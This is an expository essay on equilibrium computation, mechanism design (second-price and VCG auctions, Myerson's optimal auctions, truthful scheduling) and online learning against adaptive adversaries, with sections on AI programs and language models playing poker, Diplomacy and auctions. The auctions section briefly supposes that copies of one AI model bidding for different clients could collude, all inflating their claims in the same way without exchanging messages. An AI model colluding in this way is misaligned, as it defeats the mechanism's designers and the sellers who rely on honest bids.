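Economists often use equilibrium to predict behaviour. If no efficient algorithm can find a game's equilibrium, it is hard to see how the players could reliably reach it, since their adjustments to one another are also a kind of computation. Aaronson argues that anyone who cites the existence of equilibria in a debate about free markets should consider how hard those equilibria are to find.

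The hard games are built to encode circuits. Equilibria are easy to compute for Pigou's drivers, for zero-sum opponents, and for most games with random payoffs. But Chen and colleagues proved that making small random changes to a hard game's payoffs does not, in general, make it easy, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomized algorithm. The hard games are therefore not isolated cases. It is unknown whether any real market resembles one.

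Behavioural economists object more directly that people depart from equilibrium even in games simple enough to solve on paper. In a game Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported on in 2001, two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who claimed less also takes a bonus from the other. If both plan to claim 300, either can gain by claiming 299, then the other by claiming 298, and so on down to 180. Both claiming 180 is the only equilibrium for any bonus above one cent. About 80% of players claimed 180 when the bonus was 180 cents, but about the same share claimed 300 when it was 5 cents.

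Theorists commonly reply that equilibrium describes where play settles after people gain experience, not what they do on a first attempt. They add that a theory that allows any mistake predicts nothing, and that the main alternatives keep much of the standard theory. For instance, a level-2 player still chooses the best reply to an imagined level-1 player.

This reply is convincing for commuters, who drive the same roads every morning and notice when another route is faster. It is much weaker for people who play an unfamiliar game only once. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the standard prediction did far worse than a behavioural model that combined the payoffs with data on how people reason.

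### Poker without psychology, Diplomacy with it

A poker player can decide when to bluff by calculation, without reading the opponent. Suppose Alice and Bob each put $1 in the pot. Alice draws a winning or a losing card with equal probability, and only she sees it. She can bet another $1 or give up the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold or match the bet to see her card.

Alice always bets with a winning card. Let b be the probability that she bets with a losing one. When Bob sees a bet, he loses $1 by folding. If he calls, he wins $2 if she is bluffing and loses $2 if not, so on average he gets (2b − 2)/(1 + b). The two choices are equally good when b = 1/3. A similar calculation shows that Bob should call two thirds of the time. If Alice bluffs with a losing card a third of the time, whether Bob is timid or bold, she wins about 33 cents a hand on average, and Bob cannot reduce this by playing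 differently.

Full-size poker has far too many situations to solve by hand, so programs approximate the equilibrium. *Poker Arena* (2026) names the main method, counterfactual regret minimization, which dates from 2007. The program plays against itself many times. At each decision, it records how much more every other move would have earned, then favours the moves with the largest totals. This is a form of no-regret learning, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average of the strategies approaches an equilibrium. In 2015, researchers used a version of it to essentially solve two-player poker with fixed bet sizes.

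Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker with unlimited bets in 2017, and Pluribus did the same at a six-player table in 2019. Both learned by playing against themselves, without records of human games. The minimax theorem explains why this was enough for Libratus, but it does not cover six-player games, so it does not explain Pluribus's success.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate privately, form alliances and often break them. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, trained on records of human games and messages, reached human level in online games against people. The rules don't determine whether one player will trust another, so Cicero needed a model of human psychology as well as goals. It predicted what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far, and planned its moves around those predictions without straying too far from how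 people play. A program trained only against itself can settle on conventions that human allies don't share, as happened with the AI cooks that worked well only with copies of themselves.

### Language models as players

Unlike these specialized programs, language models are trained on a great deal of writing about games. *PokerSkill* (2026) notes that this includes strategy books, expert commentary and the output of poker solvers, but that the models struggle to apply this knowledge. According to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), GPT-5.3, the strongest model in one benchmark, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands to a strategy close to equilibrium. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

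Newer models do better, at least in smaller games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new two-player betting games so that the models could not have memorized the solutions. The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against them. The five strongest models broke even. In 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other move would have earned more against the equilibrium opponent.

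A player can break even against an equilibrium player and still be easy to exploit. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always shows heads breaks even against a fair coin. The models rarely randomized, much as Foster found, so an opponent could learn to predict them. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal by exploiting the strongest models, but the estimate assumes that the models' other moves follow the equilibrium.

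The same study also tested whether thinking about the opponent helps. Models that wrote more about planning ahead won more in games that reward planning, but writing more about the opponent brought no such gain. However, each match was a single deal against a stranger, so the models could learn little about their opponents. When the researchers gave models the exact strategy of a programmed opponent, the models earned about 0.7 chips more per game. In the games with known solutions, GPT-5.4's replies improved from 81% of the way between the worst and best possible to essentially the best.

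*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave models more opportunity to learn about each other. Ten models played 900,000 hands of poker in batches of 100, and they could review all earlier hands in the batch, including the opponent's cards. GPT-5.2 won about 47 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5 mini lost 95. The design does not show how much of a model's gains came from adapting to an opponent and how much from better play in general.

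The models also played Werewolf, in which two secret werewolves try to persuade six other players to vote out the wrong people. Gemini 3 Pro came first in Werewolf and chess but lost money at poker, so skill in one kind of strategic game is a poor guide to skill in another. The models also may not adapt as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes them as reasoning to the same depth throughout a repeated game, a depth set largely by the type of game.

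Negotiation games require the most knowledge of what other players want and believe. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a way for any language model to play Diplomacy with full negotiation. In one test, the model plays France, with all the other powers allied against it, and must persuade them to improve relations. It is told that the other powers expect manipulation and will resist it, and that it might try a different approach with each one. Those approaches depend on what each listener will believe, so the model cannot find them by solving for an equilibrium of the board game.

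## Can rules for self-interested participants be designed without predicting them?

Diplomacy players have to guess what their allies will believe, because the rules leave so much open. A game's designer can sometimes write rules that spare players this guesswork. Economists call this mechanism design, and *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) repeats a common description of it as "inverse game theory". Game theorists work out how people will play under given rules, whereas mechanism designers start with the result they want, such as a painting going to whoever values it most, and look for rules that produce it. This is difficult because only the participants know what they value, and they may lie if lying benefits them.

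### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose a school sells an old piano by sealed bids, and the piano is worth $100 to Bea. If the winner pays her own bid, Bea gains nothing by bidding $100. She would like to bid just above her strongest rival, so she has to guess what that rival will bid. In 1961 William Vickrey analysed a different rule, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The VCG Mechanism*, prove by cases that under this rule Bea can do no better than bid $100, whatever the others bid.

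If she bids less, say $80:

- When p is below $80, she wins and pays p, just as she would with an honest bid.
- When p is between $80 and $100, she loses a piano that she could have had for less than it is worth to her.
- When p is above $100, she loses either way.

If she bids more, say $120:

- When p is below $100, she wins and pays p either way.
- When p is between $100 and $120, she wins but pays more than the piano is worth to her.
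- When p is above $120, she loses either way.

The same cases cover every other bid. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof, or truthful, if honesty is dominant for everyone. The argument doesn't require predicting what Bea's rivals will bid, because it holds for every p, including one that a rival typed by mistake.

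If the school considers more elaborate auctions, the revelation principle lets it limit its search to those in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which everyone reports their values honestly, honesty is an equilibrium, and the results are the same. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proves this in a few lines, and a first-price auction can illustrate the proof. If two bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from zero to a known maximum, each bids half her value in equilibrium. The new auctioneer asks for the bidders' values, halves them and runs the old auction with those bids. If Bea, whose value is $100, could gain by reporting $80, she could have gained in the old auction by bidding $40 instead of $50, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

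Honest bidding still depends on prediction here, because halving is correct only for that distribution of values. The auctioneer, rather than the bidders, now has to guess the distribution. No one has to make this guess in a second-price auction.

### Paying for the harm to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to many other kinds of choice. Let vᵢ(x) be the value that participant i reports for outcome x. The mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest total reported value and charges participant i

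pᵢ = max over x of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*),

where x ranges over the outcomes that would be available without i. The first sum is the most that the others could have had if i had stayed away, and the second is what they actually get. Everyone therefore pays for the harm that their presence does to the rest.

For example, a village hall can be rented for the morning, the afternoon, or both. Ann needs the whole day, which is worth $100 to her. Bob wants only the morning, worth $70 to him, and Cat wants only the afternoon, worth $60 to her. Bob and Cat get the hall because their combined $130 is more than Ann's $100. Without Bob, Ann would get the hall, and the others would receive $100 of value in total. With him, they receive only Cat's $60, so Bob pays the $40 difference. By the same reasoning, Cat pays $100 − $70 = $30, and Ann pays nothing.

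Bob's gain is 70 − 40 = $30, which is also the total value of $130 minus the $100 that the others could have had without him. His report can't change the $100, and it can affect the total only by changing the outcome. An honest report already makes the mechanism choose the outcome with the highest total, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

The hall collects only $70, although Ann would have paid up to $100. The proof also covers only one liar at a time. If Bob and Cat both claim that their slots are worth $100, each pays 100 − 100 = 0. A designer worried about this has to judge which participants are likely to collude. According to Singh and de Raaij, Facebook, Twitter and Google have all used VCG at some point to sell advertising positions, but advertisers find it hard to predict what they will pay.

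### Beliefs return with revenue

VCG maximizes total value, but a seller who wants to maximize revenue also needs to know something about the bidders' values. If Bea is the only bidder, a second-price auction gives her the piano for nothing. The school can prevent this with a reserve price r, the lowest price it will accept. If Bea's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, she buys with probability 1 − r, so the school's expected revenue is r(1 − r). This is largest at r = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

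With two such bidders there are three cases:

- Both values are below r, with probability r², and the school keeps the piano.
- Exactly one is above r, with probability 2r(1 − r), and the winner pays r.
- Both are above r, with probability (1 − r)², and the winner pays the lower value, which averages r + (1 − r)/3.

The expected revenue is

2r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²(r + (1 − r)/3) = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³.

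Its slope is 2r(1 − 2r), so the best reserve is again 1/2. The school then expects 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve.

Myerson proved that no other kind of auction earns more. The proof replaces each value v with a "virtual value",

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f is the density of F. The subtracted term reflects what the seller has to concede to bidders with higher values so that they don't pretend to have the value v. The seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, provided that a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no gain. In this example the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2, so the school should keep the piano unless someone values it at 1/2 or more.

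A seller who is wrong about F can lose a lot. If values lie between 0 and 0.4, a reserve of 1/2 earns nothing, while an auction without a reserve would earn about 0.13. Bidders still have no reason to lie, because their incentives do not depend on the seller's beliefs. This guarantee is weaker if bidders are unsure of their own values. If each bidder would revise her estimate of the piano's value after learning the others' estimates, the payment rule has to allow for these revisions, and a designer who misjudges them may give bidders a reason to lie.

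Beliefs matter in another way when bidders' values are correlated. In one of Myerson's examples, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and their values agree two thirds of the time. The seller charges the winner her reported value and requires any bidder who reports 10 to take a bet, in which she pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other also reports 10. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on the bet on average. One who hides a value of 100 loses 15 on average, which exactly cancels her gain from lying. When both are honest, the seller collects the object's entire value, 70 on average. But honesty is now a best reply only to an honest rival, and in a second equilibrium both bidders always claim 10.

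Sellers can estimate F from data. *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Roughgarden, 2016) describes an experiment at Yahoo, which in 2008 had a reserve price of 10 cents a click for every search term. Researchers used past bids to estimate advertisers' values for about half a million terms and found that the best reserve was often 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo moved its reserves halfway to the recommended prices, and its auction revenue rose by several percent. But to infer values from bids, the researchers had to assume that advertisers were playing a particular equilibrium.

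Finding another bidder can be worth more than knowing F. With three bidders and no reserve, the school expects 1/2, compared with 5/12 from two bidders and the ideal reserve. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that one extra bidder always makes up for not knowing F, as long as bidders' values are independent and F meets a mild technical condition.

### What truthfulness costs a scheduler

Nisan and Ronen brought these ideas into computer science in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001). They argued that computers on the internet belong to different people, and that an owner may change what her computer does if following the protocol is not in her interest. In their main example, n machines must share a set of jobs. Only a machine's owner knows how long it takes to do each job, and she wants high payments for little work. The designer wants all the jobs finished as early as possible.

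One truthful mechanism auctions each job separately. The fastest machine gets the job, and its owner receives a payment equal to the second-fastest machine's time. Suppose ten machines share ten jobs, and the first machine needs 59 minutes for any job while the others need 60. The first machine gets every job and takes 590 minutes, although the jobs would be finished in 60 if each machine took one. With n machines, the mechanism never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below n, but could prove only that none can guarantee a ratio below 2.

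For almost two decades other researchers raised this bound only slowly, to 3, before a result that grew with the square root of n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023), in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, finally established n. They rely on a condition that every truthful mechanism satisfies. Fix the other machines' reports, and let one machine change its reported times from tⱼ to t′ⱼ. Let aⱼ be 1 if it received job j before the change and 0 if not, and let a′ⱼ be the same after the change. Then

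Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)(t′ⱼ − tⱼ) ≤ 0.

For a single job, this means that a machine cannot win the job by reporting that it is slower. Christodoulou and colleagues use the condition to find a case with n − 1 jobs, each of which can be done either by the first machine or by a different partner. The mechanism gives all of these jobs to the first machine, which needs about n − 1 hours, while the partners could have done them in parallel in one hour. Adding an hour-long job that only the first machine can do raises the ratio of the mechanism's finishing time to the best possible one to n.

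Unlimited computing power would not reduce the loss, which comes entirely from having to ask owners who can lie. Randomizing roughly halves it. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that a mechanism that makes honesty each owner's best choice on average cannot guarantee better than (n + 1)/2, and an earlier mechanism achieves (n + 5)/2. For ten machines, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 5.5 and 7.5. If the designer can time the machines and pay owners afterwards, a truthful mechanism by Nisan and Ronen always finds the best schedule, although computing it takes exponential time. They also warn that if the best outcome is too hard to compute and the designer uses VCG with a good approximation instead, honesty is usually no longer a dominant strategy.

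### People who misplay a simple auction

Bidders may not notice that honest bidding is a dominant strategy. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) compares the sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Dropping out when the price reaches your value has the same result as submitting your value as a sealed bid, so standard theory predicts no difference between the two auctions.

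The experiment had 144 participants in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds with sealed bids, and the other half played ten with a clock. Each person's value was a group-wide amount between $10 and $110 plus a private amount of up to $20. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. In the last five rounds, the average differences were $4.99 and $1.77. These are large errors, since the winner could expect a profit of only about $4 if everyone bid honestly.

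Li found the same pattern when participants divided four cash prizes whose values everyone could see. Some groups submitted ranked lists, which a computer processed in order of priority, and others took turns choosing. Listing the prizes from largest to smallest is a dominant strategy, but 36% of the games with lists ended in the wrong allocation, compared with 7% of the games with turns. When 404 people played once for stakes twelve times as high, the figures were 40% and 8%.

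Li's explanation is that some dominant strategies are obvious and others are not. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where it differs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. Suppose the clock shows $60 and Bea's value is $100. Quitting gives her nothing, and staying in until $100 can't lose her money, so staying is obviously right. In a sealed-bid auction, bidding $120 might win the piano for $50, while bidding honestly might win nothing. Bea has to compare the two bids at each possible p, as in the proof, to see that honesty is still better.

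This is probably only part of the explanation. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a "passive clock", where people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock determine the result. By Li's definition, this format is no more obvious than an ordinary second-price auction, but it removes about half the difference in honest bidding between sealed bids and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave.

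People also make these mistakes outside the laboratory. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries on truthful systems that match applicants to places. A substantial share of applicants misreport their preferences, and misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and among those who expect stronger competition. Designers cannot always switch to an obvious mechanism. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) notes that no obvious mechanism maximizes total value for several items, even if a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items in it.

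Bidders also have to trust the seller, who could invent a second-highest bid just below the winner's. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) cites a proof that, for one item, the ascending clock auction is the only revenue-maximizing auction that is both strategy-proof and credible. An auction is credible, roughly, if the seller has no reason to break the rules in ways that bidders can't detect.

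### Does a dominant strategy end the need to predict?

As a bidder, Bea only has to decide what the piano is worth to her, and learning her rivals' plans would not help her.

It is less clear whether the designer needs to predict the participants. The theorem that honesty is dominant is an inequality that holds for every value and every set of reports. The scheduling problem can even be stated without the owners, because any allocation rule that satisfies the condition on aⱼ and tⱼ becomes truthful with suitable payments. A mathematician could therefore prove the Nisan–Ronen conjecture as a statement about functions, without knowing that the numbers represent anyone's interests.

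But the school cannot tell from the inequality alone who will get the piano. To conclude that it goes to the person who values it most, the designer has to assume that people maximize their value minus their payment. Nisan and Ronen openly assume that participants "rationally optimize their utility". A bidder who dislikes the likely winner might bid above her own value to raise the winner's price. The theorem would still be true, but the piano might go to someone who doesn't value it most.

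By the three-way test, the second-price auction depends on a goal, although the designer doesn't need to know how much each bidder values the item. Setting a reserve price requires assuming a distribution of those values. Choosing between sealed bids and a clock requires some psychology, because the designer needs to know which comparisons people find hard. The level-k model that predicted play in hide-and-seek doesn't help with this choice, because a level-k player would bid honestly in any strategy-proof auction, where honesty is a best reply to whatever she imagines the others doing. A rule against modelling goals would allow the mathematics of truthful functions but exclude most of the work of designing an auction for people to use.

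### Auctions designed and played by AI

Nobody has a general formula like Myerson's for selling several different items, so researchers train neural networks to find good auctions. The network takes bids as input and outputs an allocation and payments. One common training method rewards revenue and penalizes whatever a bidder could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that networks trained this way rediscover reserve prices like Myerson's in single-item auctions. However, the auctions these networks produce are only approximately truthful. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) describes an alternative, GemNet, that makes honest bidding an exactly dominant strategy but provides no measure of how close its revenue is to the maximum. The same paper uses another network to calculate an upper limit on revenue.

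This training can use simulated bidders with randomly drawn values, so it needs no record of how people bid. But to measure the gain from lying, the training program has to search for each simulated bidder's most profitable lie. Hubinger's worry about world models concerned questions of this kind, about another agent's best action. Here the training program does the searching, and the finished network may contain only a pricing formula. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) offers a way to investigate this, by examining how a trained network represents the economic situation and how altering those representations changes bidders' incentives.

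AI systems can also be the bidders. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) had language models bid in sealed-bid and clock auctions and found that the formats rank in the same order for models as for people. In one variant, the researchers told the models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would drop out of an imaginary clock auction. Only the wording changed, so one could not predict an effect from any theorem about payoffs. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also compares the two formats, with three AI bidders whose values range from $0 to $49, and concludes that simple interfaces can steer AI agents. A designer who expects AI bidders may therefore still need to know how they reason. She may also need to worry more about collusion, because copies of one model bidding for different clients could all inflate their claims in the same way, as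 Bob and Cat did, without exchanging a message.

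## What does an adaptive opponent do to an online algorithm?

A bidder in a second-price auction has a strategy that serves her well whatever her rivals do. Researchers in online learning look for similar guarantees in problems that last for many rounds. An online algorithm must respond to each piece of input before it sees the next, and researchers usually judge it on input chosen by an adversary. The adversary may be able to react to the algorithm's earlier choices, and it may have a goal other than making the algorithm fail. Either can be true without the other, and they cause different problems.

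### Prediction from expert advice

A café owner decides each morning whether to put tables outside. She listens to two forecasters, one who always predicts rain and one who always predicts sun. Suppose she combines their advice using a deterministic rule. Anyone who knows the rule can work out her next prediction and write down the opposite as the next day's weather. Over 10,000 days of such weather, she is wrong every time. Exactly one forecaster is wrong each day, so the better one is wrong at most 5,000 times. Her regret, her total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, is therefore at least 5,000.

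The weather has no motive here and doesn't have to react, just as the hider in the box game doesn't have to react when the search order is fixed.

The café owner can do much better by choosing at random. Freund and Schapire described a way to do this, the Hedge algorithm, in the paper that also applied it to boosting, a method for combining weak predictors into a strong one. Let Lᵢ be the total loss of expert i so far, where the loss in each round is between 0 and 1. Hedge follows expert i with probability

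exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ),

where η controls how quickly it abandons experts who do badly. The formula has the same form as the quantal response model of imperfect attackers, with past losses in place of expected payoffs.

To bound the regret over T rounds with N experts, let W be the sum of all the weights exp(−ηLᵢ).

1. W starts at N. At the end it is at least exp(−ηL*), the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is L*.
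2. In a round where Hedge's expected loss is ℓ, W becomes at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times as large, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. After T rounds, W is therefore at most N exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is Hedge's total expected loss.
3. The lower limit on W can't exceed the upper limit. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the right side and bounds the regret by √((T/2) ln N). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Freund and Schapire. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a looser inequality in the second step, which gives a bound twice as large.

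With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so each mistake cuts an expert's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most about 107, or roughly one per hundred rounds. The café owner has only two forecasters, so her expected regret falls from 5,000 to at most 59.

Reacting doesn't help the adversary against Hedge. Each step of the proof holds for whatever losses come next, so the regret bound holds even if the adversary sees all of Hedge's earlier random choices before setting the next losses, as long as it can't see the current choice. Random losses alone cause most of the regret that an adversary could force. If ten experts are each right or wrong by the toss of a fair coin, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds, while the luckiest expert makes about 77 fewer. The average regret is therefore about 77, and no adversary can force Hedge's above 107.

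### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Regret compares an algorithm with experts who face the same inputs. This comparison makes sense for predicting the weather, which doesn't depend on the predictions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that the comparison loses much of its meaning when the losses depend on what the algorithm did earlier.

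For example, suppose a shop can sell its sandwiches for $6 or $10. After a day at $10, the customers stay away the next day, whatever the price. A shop that charges $10 every day sells nothing after the first day. Its regret is still close to zero, because on each of those days it would have sold nothing at $6 either. But if it had charged $6 from the start, it would have had customers every day.

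Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the alternative as well. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ, and let Xₜ be the action that the algorithm takes in round t. The policy regret is

E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

The second sum is what the algorithm would have lost by taking action y in every round.

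No algorithm can keep policy regret small against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take any algorithm and pick an action y that it chooses in the first round with probability p above zero. The adversary gives every action zero loss in the first round. If the algorithm's first action was y, every action has a loss of 1 in each later round. Otherwise, the losses stay at zero. The algorithm's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing a different action would give zero loss. With two actions, one of them has p of at least 1/2, so the policy regret after 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. The ordinary regret is zero, because both actions have the same loss within each round.

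Once the learner makes a certain move, this adversary prevents it from going back, like a door that locks behind whoever walks through it. The adversary has to remember the move, but it doesn't need a goal. A learner that knew how the adversary responds would avoid the move, and it could learn this without knowing why the adversary responds that way.

The problem becomes manageable if the opponent has a short memory, meaning that losses depend only on the current action and the previous m actions. The algorithm can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block as one round of an ordinary problem. For most of the block, older actions no longer affect the losses. If the algorithm's ordinary regret grows like T^(1/2), this method, from Arora and colleagues, gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3), so the excess loss per round still shrinks toward zero. The sandwich shop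 could discover its mistake by trying each price for a week. Arora and colleagues' example of a short memory is the cost of switching from one action to another, which is not an opponent in the ordinary sense.

### An opponent with something to gain

An opponent can also pursue a goal without needing to react to the algorithm's actions. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) consider a player, the optimizer, who knows that the other player, the learner, chooses actions with an algorithm such as Hedge. In the following version of their example, each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

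| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if she announces that she will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she can't average more than 0 against any reply. The best she can do by announcing a strategy is therefore 0, which economists call the Stackelberg value of the game.

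Suppose they play 10,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimizer plays Top 5,000 times and then Bottom 5,000 times. After the first half, Left has a total of 500, Middle has −5,000 and Right has 0. Left drops behind Right 500 rounds after she switches. Middle is now the best reply to Bottom, but its total takes the entire second half to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 4,500 rounds, and the optimizer collects 9,000.

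Deng and colleagues prove that this schedule works against any "mean-based" algorithm, such as Hedge, that rarely picks an action whose past total is well below the best. To plan the schedule, the optimizer needs to know her own payoffs, the learner's payoffs and how the learner learns. By the three-way test, this requires both a goal and a psychology, although the psychology is only three running totals. She deliberately shapes the learner's experience so that it will later behave in ways that suit her. Under a rule against modelling agents, the case for excluding this is stronger than for anything else in online learning.

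The learner gained 500, lost 500 and then earned nothing, for a total of 0. It would also have earned 0 by always playing Right or always playing Middle. Its regret, the usual measure of performance, is zero. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) concludes from a similar calculation that such learners are "predictable" and not necessarily exploitable. That seems fair here, since the learner would also have earned 0 if the optimizer had announced her best strategy. But the learner would have earned 4,500 more if it had played Middle every time it played Right.

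Swap regret measures this kind of missed opportunity by comparing the learner with a version of itself that consistently replaces each action with another. Deng and colleagues show that an optimizer can't do noticeably better than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. Some algorithms keep swap regret low against every sequence of losses, so the learner's designer doesn't need to know the optimizer's objective. In zero-sum games, low ordinary regret is enough protection.

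Finding the best way to exploit a learner is much harder than defending against exploitation. Deng and colleagues described it as a problem of steering the learner's totals through space, and did not know how to solve it in general. The optimizer can also do worse when she faces more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a two-learner game in which she earns less than the Stackelberg value.

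### Paging

When a computer's fast memory is full, it has to choose which page of data to remove before it can load another. Suppose the memory holds 100 pages and a program uses 101. If the computer follows a deterministic rule, an adversary can always request the one page that is missing, so every request causes a page fault. Someone who knew all the requests in advance would remove the page whose next request is furthest away, and would have at most one fault in every 100 requests.

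Computer scientists measure an online algorithm by its competitive ratio, the largest factor by which its cost can exceed the best possible cost in hindsight, apart from a fixed amount. For a memory that holds k pages, no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below k, and removing the least recently used page achieves k.

*Competitive Paging Algorithms* uses the marking algorithm to show how much randomness helps. The computer marks each page when the program requests it, and makes room by removing a random unmarked page. When every page in memory is marked and the program requests one that isn't there, the computer erases the old marks and starts a new phase.

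With 101 pages, each phase starts with one certain fault, and the page that the computer removes is equally likely to be any of the 100 old ones. The next request for an old page therefore causes a fault with probability 1/100. After that request, the missing page is equally likely to be any of the 99 old pages still unmarked, so the next new request causes a fault with probability 1/99, and so on down to 1/2. The expected number of faults in a phase is

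1 + 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 = H₁₀₀ ≈ 5.2,

where H_k stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is close to ln k. Even the ideal schedule has about one fault per phase, so the ratio is about 5.2 instead of 100.

If the program uses more pages, the marking algorithm's ratio can be almost twice as high, but *On-Line Paging against Adversarially Biased Random Inputs* lists two algorithms, more complicated than marking, that achieve exactly H_k. To prove that no online algorithm can do better, the adversary simulates the algorithm under every possible outcome of its random choices and chooses requests based on how likely each page is to be missing. This takes a huge amount of computing, but the adversary never sees an actual random choice, so it can write the whole list of requests beforehand.

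The ratio of 5.2 depends on the adversary not seeing which pages the computer removes. An adaptive adversary sees which page was removed and asks for it. The algorithm's cost is compared with the adversary's own cost of serving the same requests, and *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two adaptive adversaries by how they serve them. An adaptive online adversary must decide which of its own pages to remove as it makes each request, while an adaptive offline adversary waits until the end and then serves the whole list at the lowest possible cost.

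Their proof that randomness is useless against the offline adversary treats the problem as a game. One player makes requests and the other answers them. The requester wins if the answerer's cost ever exceeds a given multiple of the best cost in hindsight. A winning strategy for the requester would beat every deterministic algorithm, and therefore every randomized one, because a randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic algorithms. So if some randomized algorithm guarantees that multiple, the requester has no winning strategy. From any position where the requester can't force a win, each request has some answer that leads to another such position. Always giving that answer is a deterministic algorithm that guarantees the same multiple.

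For paging, this means no randomized algorithm can have a ratio below 100 against the offline adversary, and some do much worse. Removing a page uniformly at random has a ratio of 100 against the adaptive online adversary, but the offline adversary can raise it to 100 × H₁₀₀, or about 519. The two adversaries see the same things and neither has a goal. They differ only in how the comparison cost is calculated.

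The theorem shows that a deterministic algorithm exists, but it doesn't always provide a way to compute it. It can also fail when several computers must act without knowing the state of the whole system. *The Scheduler is Very Powerful in Competitive Analysis of Distributed List Accessing* (2018) gives a case where a randomized algorithm has a ratio of 23/16 against the offline adversary, while the best deterministic algorithm has a ratio of 3/2.

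Paging is a special case of the k-server problem, in which k servers, such as repair vans, move around a map to meet requests, and the cost is the total distance they travel. In 1988 Manasse, McGeoch and Sleator conjectured that a deterministic algorithm can achieve a ratio of k on every map. *The k-server conjecture is true* (Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński, 2026) proved this in September by showing that an existing method, the work function algorithm, achieves this ratio. For each arrangement of the vans that would meet the new request, the algorithm computes the shortest total distance the vans could have travelled to serve all requests so far and end in that arrangement. It then adds the distance needed to move there from their current positions, and picks the arrangement with the lowest sum.

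That is an internal search by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although it involves no model of an opponent. A good guarantee may not require such a search. The Harmonic algorithm sends a van with probability inversely proportional to its distance, so a van one mile away is three times as likely to go as a van three miles away. *The Harmonic Online k-Server Algorithm Is Poly(k)-Competitive* (Huang, November 2026) proves that Harmonic's ratio is at most 2k⁴ against adaptive online adversaries. This is much worse than k, but the best previous bound for Harmonic grew exponentially with k, and the algorithm needs no memory of earlier requests.

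### What adversarial data costs a learner

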